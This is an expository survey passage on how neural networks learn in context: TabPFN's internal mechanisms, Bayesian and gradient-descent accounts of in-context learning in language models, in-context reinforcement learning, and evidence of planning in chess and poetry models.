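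Even for a posterior with a single peak, a point estimate leaves out the posterior's width, so predictions made as if the estimate were certain are overconfident.

A label predictor can also serve as a parameter estimator. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes how to do this with TabPFN and a simulator. The user draws parameters from a prior, simulates data from each, and makes a table with the data as inputs and the parameters as labels. For the coin, each row would hold the number of heads in four simulated tosses, labelled with the bias that produced them. As the table grew, an ideal predictor's output for a row with three heads would approach the posterior 20b³(1 − b). TabPFN's output also depends on how well its prior suits such tables.

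### The amortization gap

An inference network's answer can differ from the exact posterior because the form of its output is too limited. A network that outputs a single bell curve cannot represent the two peaks at 2 and −2, whatever its weights. A second error, the amortization gap, is how much worse the network's answer for a dataset is than the best answer of the same form fitted to that dataset alone. This gap arises because the network uses one set of weights for all datasets.

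For example, after three heads and one tail the exact probability of heads is 2/3. If a network outputs 0.7, its expected log loss is about 0.004 bits higher than if it had output 2/3. The network could have output any probability, so the whole difference is an amortization gap. When the output can represent the exact posterior predictive, the average amortization gap over datasets from the prior equals the Bayes gap.

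To measure this gap, researchers have to compare the network with an exact answer. A benchmark score cannot isolate the gap, because it also includes the loss that even the exact Bayesian predictor would have and any error from an unrealistic prior.

#### Data from the training prior

*Universal priors* (2026) makes such a comparison for a network that estimates many hidden quantities drawn from one of several distributions, without being told which. With 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, the researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian estimate. They chose candidates for which even this estimate is noticeably less accurate than it would be if the distribution were known. The network's distance from the exact estimate was small relative to that unavoidable loss of accuracy.

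*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a 10-layer transformer on regression tasks drawn from a mixture of several groups. The transformer approximated the Bayesian predictor in all the settings tested, but less closely when more input dimensions or more groups made the inference problem harder.

#### More data

Larger datasets make accurate inference over parameters harder in one respect, because the posterior becomes narrower. In the example with two points and a noise variance of 1, the slope's posterior variance is 1/6. If a network's estimate of the slope is too high by 0.05 but its variance is correct, its divergence from the exact posterior is 0.0075 nats. With a hundred copies of the same two points, the posterior variance falls to 1/501, and the same error gives a divergence of about 0.63 nats.

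Predictions are much less sensitive. At x = 3, the corresponding divergence between the predictive distributions rises only from 0.0045 to 0.011 nats, because label noise hides most of the error in the slope. A network can therefore predict labels well and still give a poor posterior over parameters.

Inputs longer than those in training cause another problem. In Zhang and colleagues' single linear layer, adding examples at test time could not remove the error caused by training on short prompts. The theory in *Universal priors* describes predictions on longer inputs with an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α. With α = ½, a predictor that sees 30 heads and 10 tails would behave as if it had seen 15 and 5. TabPFN-3's attention layers rescale their queries according to input length, which its developers say improves generalization to large tables.

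#### Depth

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six tabular networks, including three versions of TabPFN. They trained a separate output module for every layer and found that they could already get good predictions from early layers. They also trained a network that applied one layer repeatedly. It performed comparably to a six-layer network while using 20% as many parameters.

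These results concern accuracy on prediction tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about the amortization gap. They suggest that a network needs several rounds of computation more than it needs several different layers. An iterative algorithm would fit these results, but so would many other ways of gradually refining a prediction.

#### Distance from the training prior

Poor predictions on unfamiliar data do not by themselves show that a network is far from exact inference, since exact inference from the wrong prior can predict just as poorly. Testing whether predictions change when columns are reordered avoids this problem, because the exact posterior predictive does not depend on column order if the prior treats all columns alike. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN v2 and two similar networks, TabICLv2 and Mitra.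 They found that reordering the columns of a real dataset could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, except in Mitra, whose architecture ignores column order.

TabPFN's software reduces such inconsistencies by averaging the predictions for several rearranged and transformed copies of the table. Biloš and colleagues also removed much of the dependence on column position by deleting parameters that encode it, with almost no loss of accuracy.

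### What researchers have found inside TabPFN

Biloš and colleagues gave a simple description of how TabPFN v2 classifies a row. In the tenth of its 12 layers, the row to be classified attends strongly to a few labelled rows. Adding up the attention weights for each label gives a vote. If two rows labelled A receive weights of 0.7 and 0.2, and a row labelled B receives 0.1, the vote gives A a probability of 0.9.

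On 49 datasets, this vote had an average accuracy of 0.804, compared with 0.854 for the full network, and its probabilities correlated with the network's at 0.89. The match was better for two classes than for ten. To test whether the network depends on the attention pattern, the researchers made the attention in that layer uniform. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class.

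TabICLv2 is similarly accurate but uses a different method. Averaging its final internal vectors for each class, then assigning a new row to the class with the nearest average, gives an accuracy of 0.854, against 0.864 for the full network. The vote reaches only 0.470 on TabICLv2, and the class averages reach only 0.523 on TabPFN v2. Networks trained for the same kind of Bayesian prediction can therefore learn different methods.

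A vote is closer to nearest-neighbour averaging than to a gradient step. It also cannot be the whole algorithm for numerical predictions. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), any weighted average of the labels lies between 2 and 3, but the Bayesian prediction at x = 3 is 4. Biloš and colleagues say their rules describe the networks' behaviour, and do not claim that the networks compute them internally. Most of the computation may go into deciding which rows are similar, and the earlier layers could do that in many ways.

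*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes two small studies that looked for intermediate quantities. In the first, the researchers gave TabPFN v2 tables in which each label was ab + c. Linear probes recovered the product ab from the middle layers, as expected if the network multiplies before it adds. In the second, which used a linear task, the researchers could not find a single probe that read the regression coefficients across separate tables. Probes did recover the coefficients when all the tasks were in one table, but the researchers suspect that these probes recognized which task a row belonged to.

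Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, switched off attention heads in TabPFN-2.5 and measured the change in its predictions. The most important head was in the first layer for the task ab + c, and in the second-to-last layer for the square of a sum of 50 inputs. They caution against general conclusions because they tested only these two artificial tasks. They also tried to improve predictions by adding a fixed vector to the activations, a method that can work in language models, but vectors calculated from some rows did not help on others.

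Other information does have a consistent form. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, gave seven PFNs points from sine waves. A linear probe recovered the wave's frequency across different datasets, explaining at least 95% of its variation. Frequency matters for Bayesian inference because it indicates how quickly similarity should fall with distance between inputs, which a Gaussian process also requires.

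The researchers checked that networks use this information. In a small PFN trained only on decision trees, they took the 16 of 192 activation directions most related to frequency and replaced the activations along them with those from another dataset. This produced 68% of the change in predictions that a full transfer would give, compared with 6% for 16 random directions. Decision trees contain no sine waves, so a network can develop this representation without a prior built from waves.

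Nobody has identified the complete algorithm inside TabPFN. The vote describes a late step in classification, and frequency is one quantity that affects the result. Sharma and colleagues note that it is still an open question how such networks use the context to set the similarity between rows. These findings do not show that TabPFN performs gradient descent, or that it explicitly compares hypotheses and averages their predictions.

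### Building the inner computation into the architecture

Engineers can avoid some of the work of inferring what a network computes by specifying part of the computation themselves. TabPFN-3's output module for classification compares an unlabelled row with the labelled rows and averages their labels, weighted by attention. The weights show how much each labelled row contributed to the average, but the vectors that the module compares still come from learned layers.

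The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced, goes further and solves an optimization problem. Each position supplies a key k and a value v. The layer finds the matrix W that minimizes

½ Σ ‖v − Wk‖² + ½λ‖W‖²

over the positions so far, then applies W to the current query. This is ridge regression from keys to values, with λ setting the penalty.

The layer updates its earlier result at each position instead of starting again. For one-dimensional keys and λ = 1, it stores a number r, which starts at 1 and becomes r − (rk)²/(1 + rk²) when a new key k arrives. With keys 1 and 2, r goes from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/6. If the values are 2 and 3, the sum of keys times values is 8, and multiplying it by r gives a fitted weight of 8/6. For the query 3, the output is 4, the exact ridge prediction. MesaNet (2025), a later version, solves the same kind of problem with the conjugate gradient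 method, which approaches the solution in repeated steps.

Researchers need probes and interventions to find out whether an ordinary attention layer is carrying out a regression. A mesa-layer has the regression objective built in, and an observer can inspect the fitted matrix and its error. The network still learns which keys and values to supply, so an observer can tell from the formula that the layer is fitting values to keys, but not what those keys and values represent.

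*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) applies a similar idea to Bayesian neural networks. For each hidden layer, a small inference network turns every labelled example into a target and a noise level. An exact formula for Bayesian linear regression then gives a posterior over that layer's weights. The method samples weights from this posterior, uses them to compute the next layer's inputs, and repeats the process.

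Suppose a layer has one weight with a standard normal prior and receives two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 3. If both noise variances are 1, the posterior mean of the weight is 8/6, or about 1.33. If the inference network raises the second variance to 4, the second example counts for less and the mean falls to 3.5/3, or about 1.17. An observer can see this change, but the formula doesn't show why the inference network produced that variance. The design also stores the prior over weights separately from the inference networks, so an engineer can restrict one without changing the other. In a PFN, the same weights encode the prior and carry out the inference.

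Mittal and colleagues' iterative amortized inference learns more of the procedure during training. They argue that most amortized methods struggle with large datasets because they can process only a limited amount of data at once. Their method updates its answer one small batch at a time, as ordinary training does. A learned network calculates each update from the data, the gradient of the error, or both.

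In the parametric version, the current answer is a set of parameters for a fixed formula. For the planets, it would be an estimate of gravity. A learned update rule isn't guaranteed to reduce the error, but an observer can check whether it does by testing each estimate against the observations. The implicit version refines a prediction for one query, so it has no separate parameters to inspect.

Separating the inference step from the prediction step does not guarantee that all the inference happens in the inference step. Mittal and colleagues note that a learned predictor could take over any computation assigned to that step. A fixed prediction formula prevents this because it receives the data only through the inferred parameters, but the designer must know the right formula in advance.

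## Evidence from pretrained language models

Unlike the small networks in the earlier experiments, a language model trains on ordinary text, most of which does not consist of labelled examples. Its task prior is unknown, so researchers cannot repeat Feder and Urbanke's comparison of small transformers' predictions with an exact posterior predictive, and most of the evidence is therefore indirect.

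### Induction heads during training

The best-known evidence comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 34 transformers through training. The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed at about that level in both large and small models. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

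Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, formed in the same period of training. The change was visible in individual predictions. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

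A standard one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because an earlier layer has to copy information about the previous token into each position. When Olsson and colleagues let every key include some of the previous position's key, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. When they switched off the induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

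The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models, and for some they had only about 15 training snapshots. They point out that models may be learning to combine layers in general at this stage, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also reports that loss drops as induction circuits form, but again in small models.

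An induction head matches identical tokens and does not fit anything to the examples. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models use a looser version that also matches similar tokens. That would resemble nearest-neighbour prediction, with no inner objective that successive steps improve. They still considered in-context learning an obvious way for hidden optimization to arise in future models, whether or not it already does.

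### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the direct case for gradient descent. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which an engineer continues to train a model's weights on examples of one task. Their derivation drops the softmax from an attention layer, so that the output for a query q becomes

(W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

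Here W₀ comes from attention to the text of the question, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples, with keys k and values v. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to a weight matrix, with error signals in place of the values, so attending to examples has the same form as updating weights.

This identity holds whatever the values are, even in a network with random weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values were labels or prediction errors, which made the sum the gradient of a known loss. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients", but the algebra does not show that they reduce any loss. The claim that language models perform optimization in context therefore depends on the experiments.

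One study compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification tasks. It used the same examples, up to 32, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. To make the two procedures comparable, the fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in prompt order. Of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected, in-context learning got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two procedures also changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger. A value of 1 means the same direction, and random changes score about 0.

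The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because in-context learning got most items right anyway. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model with examples in its prompt got 92.7% of all items right and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%. The 86% doesn't reflect this large difference between the two procedures because it counts only items that fine-tuning corrected.

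#### The comparison with untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the similarity measurements on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They found that Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs before subtracting them, which makes unrelated changes look similar. For example, two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, score 0.25 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the model's average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

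They then ran the same comparison on untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, so any similarity they show cannot come from a learned optimizer. Across five of the tasks, the attention-output similarity averaged 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. For changes in attention weights, the trained model scored higher, 0.22 against 0.15, though most of that gap came from a single task.

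Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural obstacle. Fine-tuning calculates the change to an early layer from the error at the end of the network, so the change depends on all the later layers. In a forward pass, an early layer has only the output of the layers before it. They tried a variant of gradient descent that works within this limit by updating each layer from that layer's own provisional prediction. The attention-output similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

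These results are evidence against the claim that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning the model's own weights. The small-network experiments concerned a more modest claim, that the network performs gradient descent on a linear model whose parameters or predictions exist only in the activations. Deutch and colleagues distinguish the two claims and criticize the one about fine-tuning.

### The order of the examples

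In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) respond to both claims by arguing that theorems and small experiments do not show what training on text produces.

Their main argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning more than it affects gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so shuffling them doesn't change the result. The researchers gave LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023, eight labelled news items in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than they did after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common methods that process examples in sequence and so can also depend on order.

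This rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not every approximation to it. In the earlier example, two causally masked linear attention layers read (1, 2) before (2, 3) and predicted 3.78 at x = 3. With the examples swapped, they predict 3.84, because now (2, 3) cannot attend to (1, 2), instead of the reverse. Each layer's update is still aimed at reducing the same squared error. A transformer that reads from left to right could therefore run a descent-like algorithm and still be sensitive to order.

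Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer, where a small internal model might be stored. The in-context and fine-tuned lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates or training times also had little overlap, so low overlap does not distinguish gradient descent from other methods.

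Another argument is that the construction for one gradient step would make more than 99.99% of the entries in a key matrix zero, while LLaMa's matrices are much less sparse. This is weak evidence, because rotating the construction's coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing its output.

After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMa-7B classified 42% of news items correctly. With 512 examples it reached 69%, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. Eight news items are too few to teach a model the difference between business and sport. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead recognize the task and apply what it already knows.

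### Selecting a task the model already knows

The main competing account is that the examples in a prompt help the model select a task it learned in training. In the prompt "sea: mer, house: maison, dog:", the examples indicate only that the task is translation into French, and the model must have learned the word "chien" in training. Xie and colleagues describe this selection as Bayesian inference over latent concepts.

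If a model selects a task, some internal quantity should record which one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes such a quantity, found by Todd and colleagues (2023). A small number of attention heads carried a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, which triggered the model to perform it. Hendel and colleagues (2023) use the term task vector for a similar idea. In the French prompt, the vector would stand for "translate into French", and later layers would apply it to "dog".

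Researchers have tried to relate function-vector heads to induction heads across larger sets of models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examines Pythia and GPT-2 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and concludes that the two kinds of head are distinct mechanisms, though correlated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another group, "symbolic induction heads", which sit in the middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example. It argues that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors.

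A task vector does not by itself rule out optimization, because optimization can also produce a compact representation of a task. For example, given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), a network could use gradient descent to reach 1.6, the least-squares weight w in y = wx. The two accounts differ in whether the model retrieves the representation or computes it from the examples.

Tasks that conflict with a model's knowledge, or lie outside it, help show whether the model learns a task from its prompt or only recognizes a familiar one. Anwar and colleagues report that Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave a model examples with incorrect labels and found heads in late layers that copied the false information. A model that used its examples only to recognize a familiar task would not need such heads. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) uses substitution ciphers to measure how much a model learns in context. A model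 is unlikely to have seen a particular arbitrary substitution in training, so it would have to work it out from the prompt.

Anwar and colleagues consider the selection theories incomplete because these theories explain learning from labelled examples, but not learning from interactive feedback or how a model could learn a new task. A single model may well retrieve some tasks and work out others.

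### A test for Bayesian prediction

If models infer a hidden task from examples, their predictions should have certain properties that can be tested without knowing the prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one of these, the martingale property. It applies when data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally probable. A Bayesian predictor that treats data as exchangeable must, given the observations so far, assign the same distribution to the next observation as to any later one.

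The coin with three heads and one tail illustrates the property. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. Now let the predictor generate that toss itself and add it to the record. If it generates heads, the rule gives 5/7 for the following toss, and if tails, 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

A toss that the model invents contains no information about the coin, so on average it should leave the prediction unchanged. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after inventing heads and 0.5 after inventing tails would average 0.7, a change in its estimate without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this introspective hallucination. If a drug company used a language model to simulate the remaining patients in a half-finished trial, the simulated patients could shift the result in this way.

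The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. In the coin experiments, each model saw 50 tosses and then generated more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models fell outside it more often over 100. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

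Passing the test is not enough to show good inference, because a predictor that always gave heads a probability of 2/3 would pass without learning from the tosses. The researchers therefore also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as it saw more tosses. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian predictor's, while the larger GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

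Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. One qualification is that small errors accumulate in generated sequences. A model that errs on 1% of coin tosses has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers allowed for this by giving more weight to short sequences.

The test also assumes that the model treats the tosses as exchangeable, but training on text may lead a model to predict patterns. In the earlier example with two coins, someone may swap the coins after each toss. After one head, the exact Bayesian probability of heads is 0.644 for the next toss and 0.615 for the one after. This exact predictor fails the martingale test because its hypotheses include changes over time. The models' violations therefore rule out exact Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, but not Bayesian inference with a broader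 prior.

Later papers mostly claim only approximate agreement with Bayesian inference. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact equivalence does not hold for current models, since reordering examples can change their predictions. It argues that a model's total log loss can still be close to a Bayesian predictor's if their predictions are close throughout the sequence.

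*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) concludes that language models update on biased coin tosses in a roughly Bayesian way, and that poor priors may explain errors in more complex settings. For instance, a model that starts as if it had already seen 60 heads and 40 tails would, after 30 heads and 70 tails, still give heads a probability of 0.45. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.3, this estimate is too high because of the prior, even though the update is correct. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends Falck and colleagues' analysis of the martingale property.

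### The status of the gradient-descent claim

Language models learn in context, but it is unproven that they do so by gradient descent. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues judged the evidence for learned optimization overwhelming for transformers on simple supervised tasks, but said it was not yet clear whether, or when, training on language produces learned optimization.

The experiments that directly compared language models with gradient descent used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results describe older systems. More recent papers don't settle whether language models perform optimization in context, because they examine either predictions or the attention heads that carry information about the task. To show that they do, researchers would have to identify an inner objective in a language model and show that the layers reduce that objective step by step. Probes and layer replacements have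 done this in part for small networks.

The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts can both be correct, and Fan treats them as complementary. A language model could also use several mechanisms. For example, it might copy a repeated name with an induction head, retrieve a familiar task such as translation, and fit a rule to the prompt only when neither copying nor retrieval is enough.

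## Networks trained to predict agents and learners

In the regression experiments, the inner algorithm fitted a model to the numbers in a prompt. If the training data instead record agents acting to gain reward, the network has to predict their choices. The base objective is still only prediction, but the network might reduce its prediction error by learning an algorithm that itself optimizes for reward.

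Engineers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights so that the agent collects more reward. One attempt at the task is called an episode, and the total reward in an episode is called the return. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without any change to their weights, by reading a record of their earlier actions and observations.

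### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced an agent of this kind from prediction alone. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random task and train a reinforcement-learning agent on it from scratch, saving every observation, action and reward.
2. Repeat this for many tasks, which gives a collection of learning histories.
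3. Train a transformer on stretches of these histories, each long enough to cover several episodes. The loss is the log loss on every action, given what came before it.
4. Place the transformer in a new task with an empty context. Sample each action from its prediction, carry the action out, and add the result to the context. The weights stay fixed.

The recorded agents improve as they learn, so a transformer that accurately predicts the next episode predicts slightly better play than its context contains. When its predictions are used as actions, the better episode enters the context, and the transformer's prediction of the following episode can improve on it.

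One test environment, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal square. The agent sees only its own coordinates, has 20 steps per episode and receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. A harder version hides a key and a door, which allows 81² = 6,561 different tasks. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. In a third environment, Watermaze, the agent sees first-person images of a three-dimensional maze.

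Laskin and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with two other methods. Expert distillation trains the same transformer on records of agents that have already finished learning. RL², which trains a recurrent network directly for reward over several episodes, served as an approximate upper limit. Algorithm Distillation matched RL² in the grid environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert distillation mostly failed to improve. A new task requires exploration, and the experts in the training records never needed to explore.

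In-context learning depended on the number of training tasks, as it did in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer key-and-door tasks did not learn new tasks in context. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Near-optimal learning also required two to four episodes of context.

The transformer also needed fewer episodes than the agents it had learned to predict. Its training records help explain this, because they make learning look faster than it was. In the grid environments, the original algorithm ran 100 copies of each agent at once and pooled their experience, but Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately, so a single history shows improvement that took the experience of all 100. In a further experiment with a single copy, they kept only every tenth episode, which reduced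 2,000 episodes of learning to 200. A network that predicted these shortened records perfectly would improve ten times as fast as the original agents.

#### A simpler rule

The blog post *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* argues that the transformer may not have learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Dark Room, the first reward reveals the goal, so a network could wander until it finds a reward and then keep returning to that square. The post's author would find the result more impressive if a network trained in Dark Room could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

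Another of Laskin and colleagues' experiments, a bandit problem with ten slot machines, partly addresses this objection. In training, the odd-numbered machines were better 95% of the time, and in testing the even-numbered ones were. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the standard bandit algorithm whose histories it had learned to predict, while RL² did less well after the change. So the transformer responds to the rewards it receives and does not merely repeat a preference from training. But returning to whichever machine gave a reward would also work fairly well here, so this result doesn't show that the transformer learned a general learning algorithm either.

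### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training target to the best action in a given state. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts this action from a query state and a set of possibly random interactions with the task. The engineers can supply the best action during training because they know the task.

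By the same argument as for the coin predictor, the prediction with the lowest log loss is the posterior probability that each action is best. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. After one win on machine A, the probability that A is better is 0.8, so a network that samples its action from this prediction plays B 20% of the time. If it plays B and loses, the odds in favour of A rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and it then plays B only about 6% of the time. The network explores while it is uncertain and stops as evidence accumulates, although nothing in its training rewarded exploration.

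This procedure is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling for bandits. Lee and colleagues proved that the transformer's actions follow the same distribution as posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution exactly. For tasks with several steps per episode, the proof also requires slightly modified training, in which the network reads the earlier states and best actions of the current episode. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method as a special case of a broader theory, in which one algorithm collects the interactions and another supplies the actions to predict.

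The experiments roughly agreed with the theorem. On bandits with five machines, the transformer matched both Thompson sampling and UCB when it chose its own actions. In a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals held out from training, Lee and colleagues gave the transformer random interactions with an average return of 1.1, and it averaged 61.5. When the interactions included a visit to the goal, the transformer took a direct path there, much as the blog post's simple rule would.

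The transformer could also do better than the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, the machines' payouts depended on a few shared features, and the training interactions came from Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The transformer clearly outperformed that algorithm and nearly matched one that was given the features. Its training labels were the true best actions, so training did not reward it for copying the collecting algorithm's mistakes.

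### Reward signals inside a language model

A language model's training text also contains records of people and programs pursuing goals. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B for the error signal used by many reinforcement-learning algorithms. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

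Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s. The reward just received is r, and the next state is s′. The maximum is taken over the actions available in s′, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent values a move at 5 points, and the move earns nothing but leads to a state where the agent values the best action at 9. With γ = 0.99, the error is 0 + 8.91 − 5 = 3.91. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate from 5 to about 5.39 before it has received any points.

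In the first task, Llama chose left or right twice per episode, and only the second choice earned points. The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best sequence within 30 episodes, while the 8-billion-parameter model stayed at chance. Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the error described above, described the larger model's choices better than a version that considered only immediate reward.

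The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features. One feature from the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. They picked it as the best match among a very large number of features, so some of that correlation may be luck. Better evidence came from setting the feature to zero, which made Llama play worse and less like Q-learning. Removing the same layer's least correlated feature did not make its play less like Q-learning.

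Similar signals appeared in a task with no reward. Llama read a random walk among 15 words, each linked to four others, and predicted the next word. Its accuracy was 24.3%, close to the best possible 25%. One feature tracked a temporal-difference error for learning which words tend to follow a given word over the longer run, and removing that feature lowered accuracy to 18.9%. A temporal-difference signal can help a model predict a sequence, so finding one is not enough to show that the model wants reward.

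### Looking ahead in chess

To pursue a goal well, an agent often has to consider later steps before choosing the first. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the transformer in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used the network alone, which picks a move in one forward pass. Its developers had trained it to predict the output of searches by an earlier model, but not the steps that led to that output.

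The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller version could not. They altered each position slightly, then copied activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original, one square at a time. The square where the player's second move would land (the third move, counting both sides) was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares not directly involved in the alteration or the player's two moves averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

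Two other findings support this conclusion. One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, and deleting this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe on the network also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized network.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not establish that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes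 that learned priors can override look-ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also trained a chess transformer by supervised prediction, and it plays without external search. Jenner and colleagues describe it as similar to Leela's network in design and strength. They suggest it may look ahead too, but its playing strength alone cannot show this.

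### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Evidence of planning in language models comes mainly from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming lines. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated those for another word, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

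Anthropic first trained Haiku to predict text and then fine-tuned it as an assistant. Unlike Leela, Haiku was not trained on answers supplied by a search. Training on text prediction could still favour planning, because poets choose the words of a line with its rhyme in mind.

Newer studies disagree about how widespread the mechanism is. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B used this information to choose the rhyming word.

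### Pursuing reward or predicting a learner

A predictive network that collects reward may be pursuing it, in which case it would choose rewarding actions even if its context came from an agent with other aims. Alternatively, it may be predicting what a reward-seeking learner would do next, and it would stop seeking reward if the context suggested a different kind of agent. This second kind of reward-seeking can still last, because once the network acts, its own reward-seeking episodes fill the context and make more reward-seeking the most likely continuation.

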